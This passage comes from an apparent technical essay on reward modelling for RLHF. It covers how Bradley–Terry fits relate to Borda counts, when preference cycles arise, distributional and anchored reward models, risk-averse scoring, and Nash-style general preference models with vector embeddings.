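Even if everyone's utilities share a unit, a developer can't learn average utility from anonymous comparisons. Suppose people always choose the response with the higher utility. If half of them gain 3 from getting response B instead of A and the other half lose 1, B is better on average by 1. If half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, B is worse on average by 1. The data are identical because half the population chooses B in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under any continuous model of noisy choice, the developer also can't learn how responses rank by average utility without knowing something about who made each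 choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one condition under which the fit does rank responses by average utility. People's departures from the average must be independent and have the same distribution for every response, like the noise described earlier. Ordinary noise in judgment might come close to this. The grants example doesn't, because opinions differ much more about the answer that mentions grants.

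Outside that condition, even a small change in the set of responses can alter the ranking. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size:

| Response | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the pool, 49.8% prefer A to B. If C makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the fitted reward ranks B above A. If C makes up 4%, the order reverses, because A does better than B against C. Collecting more comparisons with the same proportions would only confirm the order those proportions produced.

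The fit can also rank a compromise first. In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Average utility is highest for the long and short summaries, but the fit puts the medium one first. The pool prefers the medium summary to either of the others only 50.3% of the time, so the reversal would be hard to detect with realistic amounts of data and would barely affect the policy.

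A fit is not always worse for giving extreme preferences less weight than an average would. In the grants example, the low-income students need the information, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a minority with extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

### How likely cycles are

None of the failures with five judges or two groups required a cycle. A cycle is more serious because it rules out every scalar reward, however the developer fits it. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability of a cycle when at least three people each rank the same n responses, using two models of how the rankings arise. Under impartial culture, each person independently draws a ranking, with every ranking equally likely. Under the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. A person chooses a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then chooses a second from the remaining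 responses in the same way, and so on.

Under both models, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle in the majority preferences is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The quantity that grows is n, the number of responses. The number of people stays fixed and can be as small as three. In the Luce model the weights must also stay within fixed bounds as n increases, and the constants depend on those bounds and on the number of people.

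Later papers describe this result differently. Dong and colleagues write that the probability approaches one as the number of annotators grows. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, name the right quantity but say the convergence is polynomial, while the bound is exponential.

Confusing people with responses changes the conclusion, because adding people can make cycles disappear. In the Luce model, someone ranks response i above response j with probability

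λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with log λ as the reward. The population that Liu and colleagues assume therefore has a true reward, and the cycles come from taking majorities in a small panel. For example, if three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the majorities of three randomly chosen people form a cycle 1.1% of the time. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, the chance falls toward zero as the panel grows.

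A larger set of responses is also more likely to contain at least one cycle. Under impartial culture, the majorities of three people form a cycle on any three responses with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. Ten responses contain 120 such triples, so between six and seven would be cyclic on average. The other 94% or so would have a consistent ranking. A scalar reward couldn't match every majority, but it might match most of them.

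For three responses, Liu and colleagues also simulated different ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings. About 6% of these divisions produced a cycle. They treated all divisions as equally likely, which may not be true of real populations.

Real annotators probably resemble neither model closely. Impartial culture gives a wrong answer the same chance of being ranked first as a correct one. The Luce model allows for quality, but it leaves out groups who share a taste, and the bounds on its weights rule out near-unanimous agreement on any pair. Shared standards should make cycles rarer. If annotators differ only in the length they consider ideal, and like an answer less the further it is from that length, majorities cannot form a cycle (apart from ties), as the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948. But if some annotators care most about accuracy, others about tone and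 others about brevity, their rankings could resemble the three groups in Condorcet's example, and cycles could be more common than under impartial culture. The theorem therefore doesn't give a cycle rate for a real annotation project.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works so well in practice, even though its fitted reward can rank another response above the majority's favourite, because developers usually collect only one label per pair. If exactly one person compares each pair of responses, the recorded share who prefer a given response is always 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count depends only on how many comparisons it wins. Ranking by number of pairwise wins is the Copeland rule, which always puts a response first if it beats all the others. They prove that, with one label per pair, the fitted reward recovers the majority ranking, or the overall winner, whenever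 the recorded labels contain one.

The majority in this theorem is the single recorded label. Suppose that for each pair, we pick one of the five judges at random to label it. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and B wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the fit gives all three responses equal rewards. A therefore comes first less often than B, even though most judges prefer A to each of the other responses.

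A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If it sees thousands of similar prompts with one label each, its predictions will probably approach the share of judges who prefer each response, and its ranking will move back toward the Borda count. The theorem applies most directly to a model that fits each prompt separately.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of collecting more labels. When each pair has several labels, they propose training on the majority vote as if it were a single label. With all five judges voting, this method puts A first. However, it needs many more labels, and it treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one, so it loses much of the information the RLHF policy needs about the gaps between rewards.

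### What a richer representation changes

The Borda theorem lets the reward model assign any number to any response. A real reward model can only distinguish responses that have different features. Dong and colleagues ask what happens to the excess loss as the features become more detailed. They show that it splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = KL(observed, merged) + KL(merged, predicted)

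The merged probabilities are averages of the observed ones over all the responses that the features fail to distinguish. The gap between observed and merged probabilities, called the embedding loss, measures the information that the features discard. The gap between merged and predicted probabilities, called the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from those that any Bradley–Terry reward could produce.

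They illustrate the split with the 2/3 cycle. Each response has two binary features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish A from C. The probabilities of preferring A to B and C to B are 2/3 and 1/3, which average to 1/2, so the cycle disappears from view. The best possible fit then has these losses, in nats per comparison:

| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
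|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Adding the second feature lets the model distinguish all three responses, but no scalar reward can fit the preferences among them. The loss moves from one column to the other, and the total stays the same.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost, based on the average squared cycle sum. Their calculation includes pairs that compare a response with itself, which lowers the agreement cost in this example to 0.038. The bound is 0.012, so it is valid but loose. The bound also applies only to rewards whose prediction for each pair is no more lopsided than the merged preferences. They call this condition mild, but the best fit for the five judges violates it by predicting that 78% prefer A to C when only 60% do.

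They tested the split on one artificial dataset and three real ones. The artificial data included groups of annotators with cyclic differences in taste. Jester contains ratings of jokes and Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi; the researchers converted both into pairwise preferences. MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot conversations. In each case, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the features became more detailed. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, for both ordinary reward models and DPO.

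The growing loss of agreement supports their account, but it doesn't measure cycles alone, because preferences can depart from a Bradley–Terry scale without forming a cycle. On MT-Bench, the only one of the four with language-model responses, random variation in a small number of votes could also make detailed preferences look less consistent than they are.

Something else must explain why the total loss is lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If more detailed features keep every distinction that the coarser ones made, the richer model can represent every reward the coarser one could, so its best possible total loss can't be higher. A rise in the total must therefore come from how the researchers built the features or fitted the reward. In the DPO tests, for instance, they kept the policy fixed instead of refitting it at each level. A richer model might also overfit limited data, but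 that can happen even when a true reward exists.

Dong and colleagues also studied what happens when training alternates between fitting a reward and shifting toward responses with high rewards. They show that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. In a simulation of ten rounds on the artificial data, the total excess loss rose. The process can settle only when all the responses still in use have the same reward. This setup is harsher than standard RLHF because it has no penalty that ties the policy to the starting model.

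These results mean that a bigger network won't necessarily secure realizability. It can reduce the embedding loss to zero, but if no true reward exists, the agreement cost remains. A developer who sees the loss stop improving as the network grows might conclude that the network is still too small. To test this, the developer can collect repeated votes on every pair among several responses to the same prompt, then assign each response the number that best fits the votes, without using a network. No scalar reward can have a lower loss on those votes than these numbers do, so if the network's loss is already close to theirs, a larger network can't reduce it much further.

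### What the guarantees become

The usual theorems promise that the learned reward approaches r* as the number of comparisons grows. Without r*, similar arguments can often show that it approaches the closest fit. The error then has two parts:

error = estimation error + approximation error

The estimation error shrinks as the number of comparisons, N, grows, typically in proportion to 1/√N. The approximation error is the distance between the closest fit and the actual preferences, and more comparisons of the same kind leave it unchanged.

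In Condorcet's example, with 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over the pairs, the fitted rewards of any two responses will usually differ by less than about 0.05. With a million comparisons, they will usually differ by less than about 0.005. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B approaches 1/2, even though 2/3 of people prefer A. A narrow confidence interval shows that the developer has estimated the best-fitting rewards precisely, but it doesn't measure how well those rewards match people's preferences.

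The excess loss limits how wrong the predictions can be. By Pinsker's inequality, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities is at most half the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.057 therefore allows a root-mean-square error of at most 0.168, and the actual error in Condorcet's example is 0.167. This bound holds even if no true reward exists, but it covers only pairs like those in the dataset, so it no longer applies once a policy learns to write new kinds of response.

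Guarantees about the policy are harder to keep when no true reward exists, because they bound how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy. The Borda theorem offers a substitute. If the responses in the dataset come from the starting model, the response with the highest fitted reward is the one that people prefer most often to a random response from that model. This holds for each prompt separately, assuming unlimited data and an unrestricted reward. The theorem covers only the order of the responses, so it doesn't justify maximising the average fitted reward.

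The response that wins most often against a pool can still lose to one of the alternatives. In the group of five judges, B wins 70% of its votes and A wins 60%, but most judges prefer A to B. If the developer wants a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time (the minimax winner), that policy is to always write A.

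## Replacing the single score with a distribution

When no single score fits people's preferences, one remedy is a distributional reward model, which outputs a probability distribution over scores for each prompt and response. The chance that a judge prefers response A to response B is then the chance that a random score from A's distribution is higher than one from B's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed such models for RLHF in 2023 to detect hidden context, such as differences between annotators. In the simplest version, each distribution is normal (bell-shaped), with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the two scores are independent, the preference probability is

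P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, just as it adjusts rewards under Bradley–Terry.

A wide spread, like that of the hard-to-assess response in the earlier example, brings the preference probability closer to one half without changing the means. A Bradley–Terry reward can represent a weaker preference only by moving the two scores closer together, which also changes how they compare with every other response.

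### Categorical, quantile and diffusion models

A categorical model lists a few possible scores and gives each a probability. To find the chance that A beats B, Siththaranjan and colleagues add up the probabilities of the combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a version that uses the probabilities a language model assigns to different ratings. Bradley–Terry, with its Gumbel noise, is a special case of the continuous form.

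This kind of training pushes the preferred response toward the top rating and the rejected one toward the bottom. If each pair has one label and no labels conflict, the best fit puts all the probability on the extreme ratings, with no spread. Any spread therefore depends on conflicting labels for the same or similar text.

A quantile model predicts the values that 5%, 10%, 15% and so on of the scores fall below. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains one on ratings instead of comparisons. For the 10% quantile, each point of error adds 0.1 to the loss if the prediction is too low and 0.9 if it is too high, so the average loss is lowest when 10% of ratings fall below the prediction. Dorka fits 19 quantiles for each of 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. A second network, trained on comparisons, sets the weight of each quality for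 a given prompt.

Dorka's model combines the qualities by averaging their quantiles, which can hide conflicts between them. If a response always scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, equal weights give 0.5 at every quantile, so the combined distribution has no spread even though the two scores are at opposite extremes. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, Dorka's model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts one number per quality.

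*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) uses a technique from image generation to model the distribution without choosing its shape in advance. During training, a small network learns to predict the random noise added to a known rating, given the noisy rating and a language model's representation of the text. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores that approximate the distribution.

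Wang and colleagues trained one version on 569,000 rated examples and another on 273,000 comparisons. Comparisons don't come with ratings, so the team made up targets of 0.5 for the preferred response and −0.5 for the rejected one. They also added a Bradley–Terry loss. If a response wins 70% of its comparisons, the made-up targets pull its distribution toward two peaks, even if the judges all have the same opinion of it and sometimes make random errors. Two peaks in the version trained on comparisons are therefore weak evidence of two groups of people with different opinions.

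### What the spread stands for

A wide distribution can mean that people disagree about a response, that each person's judgment of it varies, or that the model has too little data to score it.

| Source of the spread | How to measure it | With more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between people | Ask several people about the same response | It remains |
| One person's variability | Ask the same person again | It remains |
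| The model's ignorance | Compare models trained separately | It shrinks |

Anonymous comparisons can't show whether people disagree with each other or each person's choices vary. If 70% of choices favour A, perhaps 70% of people always choose A, or perhaps everyone chooses A 70% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues include both under hidden context and explicitly exclude the model's own uncertainty. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, by contrast, uses the spread to represent both the model's confidence and disagreement between annotators. A developer needs to know which of these the spread reflects, because collecting more labels can resolve the model's uncertainty but not the annotators' disagreement.

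In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that most disagreement in preference data reflects people's tastes rather than mistakes. They studied MultiPref, in which four people compare each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people rate each response. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In a sample of these disagreements, the most common cause was answer length (38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2), while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. But each person judged a pair only once, so we can't tell how many of the disagreements would remain if the same people judged the pairs again.

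Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can recognise divisive pairs. In the table, detection is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than one people agree on, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
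| Mean and variance, original training | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, revised training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Categorical, trained on ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues' original training method uses only which response each annotator preferred. The revised method also uses ties and the strength of each preference, treating a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. With this extra information, the distributional model was about as accurate as Bradley–Terry and somewhat better than chance at finding divisive pairs.

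Siththaranjan and colleagues checked for hidden context across a dataset by measuring how much of the variation in scores the text explains. In their mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 for labels based on helpfulness and 0.77 for labels based on harmlessness, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two. The lower share showed that the model's inputs were missing information, even though nothing in the training data indicated that the labels followed two standards.

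Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion model's distributions with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other) was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that used the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but worse on two others. Its distributions had several peaks for 63% of the responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. The spread follows human disagreement to some extent, but it isn't a reliable sign of disagreement about a particular response.

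### Which cycles a distribution can produce

Independent normal scores cannot produce a Condorcet cycle. In the formula above, P(A over B) is above one half exactly when A has the higher mean, so ordering the responses by their means gives a consistent ranking. These scores can therefore fit some preferences that no Bradley–Terry scale fits, but only if those preferences have a ranking.

Other shapes allow cycles. Take the three responses from the discussion of noise, whose scores are equally likely to be any of the three values listed:

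- A scores 2, 4 or 9.
- B scores 1, 6 or 8.
- C scores 3, 5 or 7.

If response A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7, each pair of responses has nine equally likely combinations of scores. A beats B in five of them, because 2 and 4 each beat 1, and 9 beats all of B's scores. B beats C in five, because 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats all of C's scores. C beats A in five, because 3 beats 2, and 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4. A categorical model with enough possible scores can represent this cycle exactly.

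Stanisław Trybuła showed in 1961 that when three independent scores form such a cycle, the three probabilities cannot all be above 0.618, whatever the scores' distributions. The three equal groups in Condorcet's example produce a cycle with probabilities of 2/3, or about 0.667, so no model that gives each response a separate, independent distribution can reproduce it.

### What separate distributions lose

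To see what goes wrong, give each group's favourite response 3 points, its next choice 2 and its last choice 1:

| Group's ranking | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each response scores 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so all three have the same distribution. A distributional reward model that learned these distributions perfectly would predict a preference probability of 1/2 for every pair, but these people's choices form the 2/3 cycle. The prediction is wrong because the model in effect draws A's score from one random person and B's from another, whereas in a real comparison both scores come from the same person.

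Zhang and colleagues partly address this by letting the two scores be correlated during training. They assume a higher correlation when more annotators call a pair a tie. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 raises the preference probability from 0.638 to 0.691. But normally distributed scores still can't produce cyclic preferences, because the response with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the correlation.

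Reproducing the cycle requires a joint distribution, which records how the scores of all the responses vary together. The joint distribution is also needed to answer practical questions, such as whether the people who dislike A would be happy with B.

### Why comparisons do not fix the spread

A Bradley–Terry reward has an arbitrary zero point, and the mean-and-variance model also has an arbitrary unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, this number can differ between prompts. A standard deviation of 2 for a medical answer and 1 for a poem therefore doesn't show that people disagree more about the medical answer.

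With only a few responses, fixing the zero point and the unit may not be enough. Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with probability 0.7 and A to C with probability 0.776. Both of these models fit exactly:

| Response | Model 1: mean | Model 1: standard deviation | Model 2: mean | Model 2: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.40 | 1 | 2.40 | 3 |
| B | 1.66 | 1 | 0.74 | 1 |
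| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The divisive response is C in Model 1 and A in Model 2. A cautious developer might choose the response with the highest 5% quantile, the score that a response falls below only 5% of the time. The developer would then choose A under Model 1 and B under Model 2, and no number of further comparisons between these three responses could show which model is right.

Three responses provide three preference probabilities, but the model has four parameters to estimate even after the zero point and unit are fixed. Five responses provide ten probabilities for eight parameters. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the model has to learn about spread from patterns across prompts.

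Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding absolute judgments. They choose two thresholds, or anchors, and label each response as below both, between them or above both, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has a 90% chance of exceeding −1 and a 30% chance of exceeding 1. Only one normal distribution fits, with a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 1.11. In general, if z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two chances, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds, then

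σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

The proof assumes that the anchor labels and the comparisons reflect the same underlying scores. In the experiments, however, the anchor labels came from other AI models, either an existing reward model or DeepSeek-V4 as a judge, because preference datasets seldom include such labels from people. Each label recorded whether the model's score for a response passed the thresholds. These labels don't measure how much people disagree. If the network could predict them perfectly from the text, the fitted spread would shrink toward zero, however divided people were.

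The anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, Bradley–Terry scored 71.7%. The mean-and-variance model scored 73.2% without anchors and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them, depending on which model supplied the labels. On PPE Preference, a benchmark of human choices, the anchored version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

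Fang and colleagues gave the anchor labels only to their own models, so the gain could have come from the extra information about quality rather than from a better estimate of the spread. Training a Bradley–Terry model with the same labels would help separate the two explanations.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also uses labels of good, normal and bad to push each response's probability into the matching part of the rating scale. For its 32-billion-parameter model, these labels raised the average score on three benchmarks from 68.5 to 68.9 but lowered the RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9.

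### Turning the distribution back into one number

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, so developers usually reduce the distribution back to a single score. Suppose response A scores 2 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2, while response B always scores 1.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1 | A |
| 25% quantile | 2 | 1 | A |
| 10% quantile | −2 | 1 | B |
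| Lowest possible score | −2 | 1 | B |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that connects several of these rules. They imagine an adversary who can replace the model's distribution with a less favourable one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary can reduce the expected reward, after adding this payment, to

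−β log(average of e^(−r/β))

where the average is over the model's original distribution. If β is very large, changing the distribution is too expensive and the result is the mean. If β is close to zero, the result is the lowest possible score. With β = 1, response A gets −0.46 and B still gets 1. For a normal distribution, the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β), so a response loses value as its spread grows.

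Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, β log(average of e^(r/β)), which gives A a value of 1.78. They derive it by treating e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty. A developer therefore has to decide whether uncertainty should raise or lower a response's value. The strength of the penalty is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues use the same β that limits how far the policy moves from its starting model, but they say this is for simplicity and the two values need not be equal.

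The formula also depends on the arbitrary unit. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, but it doubles μ and quadruples σ²/(2β). Anchors fix the unit, but someone has to choose where to put them.

Cautious rules, such as scoring each response by a low quantile of its predicted distribution, can reduce harmful choices. In the jailbreak test described earlier, the single-score model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues' categorical model did so in 32.1% of pairs when they used the mean of the distribution and in 13.4% when they used the 1% quantile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% in both cases. The improvement came from using the quantile, since the mean did worse than the single score.

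Other evidence for caution is weaker. Wang and colleagues chose the response with the highest mean score minus 0.4 standard deviations, which improved their results by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Dorka trained one policy on the mean and another on a measure that penalises low scores. The cautious policy's scores were higher at the low quantiles and similar on average, but the reward model used in training produced those scores, so they don't show that people found fewer of its responses bad.

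The case for caution depends on what the spread represents. If it represents the model's ignorance, a penalty discourages the policy from exploiting responses that the model can't score reliably. Hahami and colleagues say their variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks this kind of uncertainty. If the spread represents disagreement among people, the same penalty discourages controversial responses, including ones that a minority badly needs. Using the lowest score gives the least satisfied person a veto, while using the mean lets large gains for some people outweigh losses for others.

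Using a low quantile also requires comparing how well off different people are. In the college-admissions example, 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions Pell Grants, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10. If every user's utility is 0 when the answer leaves the grants out, mentioning them has a 10% quantile of −1, so a cautious rule leaves them out. Suppose instead that the low-income students' utility is 0 when the answer mentions the grants and −10 when it doesn't. Everyone's preferences are the same, but leaving the grants out now has a 10% quantile of −10, so the cautious rule mentions them. The mean favours mentioning them by the same amount in both cases.

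### Realizability for distributions

A distributional reward model still needs a realizability assumption, but about a distribution instead of a single score. Fang and colleagues, for example, assume that each response has a true mean and a true standard deviation, which vary smoothly with the text's features. They prove that the estimates of both approach the true values as the numbers of comparisons and anchor labels grow, at a rate limited by whichever number is smaller. The theorem also requires the scores to be normal and independent. If people's preferences don't come from such scores, more data will again lead only to the closest fit.

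This assumption is weaker than Bradley–Terry's in that it lets the spread vary between responses, but repeated votes can still refute it. Any Condorcet cycle refutes normal scores once there are enough votes to rule out chance as the cause. If all three probabilities in a cycle of three responses are above 0.618, no independent scores could have produced those preferences, whatever their distributions.

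## Replacing the reward with a model of pairwise preferences

A distributional reward model still describes each response independently of the one it is compared with. A general preference model instead takes a prompt and two responses, A and B, and directly estimates the probability that A is preferred to B, so it can represent a Condorcet cycle of any strength. But it doesn't produce a single number for training to maximise. No response in a cycle is best, so the developer needs another definition of a good policy.

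### A game between two policies

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed such a definition in 2023, under the name Nash learning from human feedback. They treat alignment as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a judge chooses between the answers. If P(π over π′) is the chance that the judge prefers the answer of policy π to that of a rival π′, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

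the lowest value of P(π over π′) across all rivals π′

This policy is the minimax winner. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because it wins only half the time against an identical policy. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees exactly one half, so no policy beats the minimax winner more than half the time.

For the cycle in which each response beats the next two thirds of the time, the solution takes only a few lines. Suppose a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against a rival that always writes A, it wins with probability

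a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3

Since a + b + c = 1, this is at least one half only if c is at least b. Against a rival that always writes B, a must be at least c, and against one that always writes C, b must be at least a. All three conditions hold only if a = b = c, so the minimax winner writes each response a third of the time. It ties with each response, and therefore with every mixture of them.

The minimax winner is less obvious when the cycle is lopsided. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The minimax winner outputs C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each, even though C beats only A, and by a small margin. This is because only B beats C, and a rival policy that outputs B loses 90% of the time when it faces A.

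If one response beats all the others, as A does for the five judges in the earlier example, the minimax winner always outputs it. Removing C from the comparisons changes which response the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks first, but the minimax winner still outputs A.

Munos and colleagues also keep the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and both players pay it. One policy tries to maximise, and its rival to minimise,

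P(π over π′) − β × KL(π, starting model) + β × KL(π′, starting model)

At the solution, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(w/β), where w is the response's win rate against the policy itself. This is the formula for the best RLHF policy with w in place of the reward. Suppose the starting model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and preferences form the 2/3 cycle. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair is the same for all three responses, so standard RLHF leaves the model unchanged. At the game's solution with β = 0.1, the model writes about 63% A, 7% B and 30% C. C's share rises because it beats A, the response the model writes most often.

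A policy trained against a fixed opponent can miss this solution. If we ignore the penalty, the best reply to that starting model is to write C every time, which wins 62% of the time. But a policy that always writes B would beat the always-C policy two thirds of the time.

In self-play, the opponent changes each round because the policy competes with its own samples. Training raises the probability of the responses that win most often. For one such procedure, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches the minimax winner, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The individual policies may not converge, and in the 2/3 cycle they can keep circling from A to C to B and back to A. The paper's experiments run three rounds and test the policy from each one, so the theorem about averages doesn't apply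 to them directly.

### Giving each response a vector

The most direct general preference model takes the prompt and both responses as one input and learns to predict the preferred one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out two drawbacks. The prediction can change when the responses swap places, even if developers shuffle the order during training. The model also has to run once for every pair, so comparing 100 responses with each other takes 4,950 runs, while a reward model needs only 100.

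Their alternative gives each response a vector, a list of numbers that does not depend on the rival. In the simplest case the list has two numbers, so that A is (a₁, a₂) and B is (b₁, b₂), and the model computes

log-odds of A over B = λ × (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

where λ is a scale that depends on the prompt. Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the two preference probabilities always add up to one. Larger versions use several pairs of numbers, each with its own λ, and add up the results.

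The expression in brackets equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B, measured counterclockwise. A response therefore beats any response that lies less than half a turn ahead of it. Responses spaced around a circle can each beat the next, which is how the model represents cycles. Bradley–Terry is the special case where λ is 1 and every vector has the form (r, 1), which reduces the expression to r(A) − r(B).

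To reproduce the 2/3 cycle, take three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The expression in brackets is 0.866 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. With λ = 0.8 (0.8004 before rounding), the log-odds are 0.693, or log 2, in each case, so each preference has probability 2/3. Independent score distributions for A, B and C could not produce a cycle with all three probabilities this high.

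Training works much as it does for a reward model, except that the final layer outputs a vector instead of a single number, and another small component sets the scales from the prompt alone.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with 2n numbers per response, the vectors can represent any preferences among n responses, as long as no preference probability is exactly 0 or 1. The models they trained use between two and eight numbers per response, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that these models can represent whatever people prefer.

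The main version of the model also fixes the length of every vector at 1, so it can't represent some of the simplest preferences exactly. Suppose A, B and C have Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0. To match these with two numbers per response, the angle from A to B must equal the angle from B to C, and the sine of the combined angle must be twice the sine of each part. But the sine of a doubled angle is always less than twice the sine of the original angle. The model can only come close, by using small angles and a large λ.

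### A fourth response that beats the other three

Suppose a fourth response, D, beats A, B and C, perhaps because each of those three is strong in one respect and weak in another, while D is good in every respect. Two numbers per response cannot represent these preferences. The vectors for A, B and C add up to zero, so the log-odds of D against each of them also add up to zero, whatever D's vector is. If D beats two of them, it must therefore lose to the third.

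D can't have positive log-odds against all three even if their vectors are unevenly spaced. Any three vectors in a plane that form a cycle have a weighted sum of zero for some set of positive weights. With the same weights, D's log-odds against the three also sum to zero, so they can't all be positive.

Four numbers per response are enough to represent both the cycle among A, B and C and the preference for D over all three. Huang, Li and colleagues use the first two numbers for the cycle and set them to zero for D. They set the other two to (1, 0) for A, B and C, and to (0, −1) for D. With λ = 1, this second pair adds nothing to the comparisons among A, B and C, but gives D log-odds of 1 against each of them, so D is preferred with probability 0.731.

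Huang, Li and colleagues also argue that no fixed number of dimensions guarantees room for a response like D. Their proof uses one arrangement of vectors for the cycle, the same in every pair of dimensions, and shows that no D can then beat every response in the cycle. But training could produce another arrangement for the same cycle, such as the one just described. The proof therefore supports only the weaker claim that a model can waste its dimensions.

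Their hybrid model avoids the problem by adding a scalar reward:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + λ × (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

For vectors of length 1 and λ = 0.8, the cyclic part lies between −0.8 and 0.8. If D has a reward of 2 and the others have 0, D's log-odds against each of them are at least 1.2, so D wins at least 77% of the time. The cycle among A, B and C does not change.

The idea behind the hybrid is that log-odds split in exactly one way into differences in reward and a remainder that averages zero for every response. The reward of a response is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting a zero for itself. The judge who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7, gives this split:

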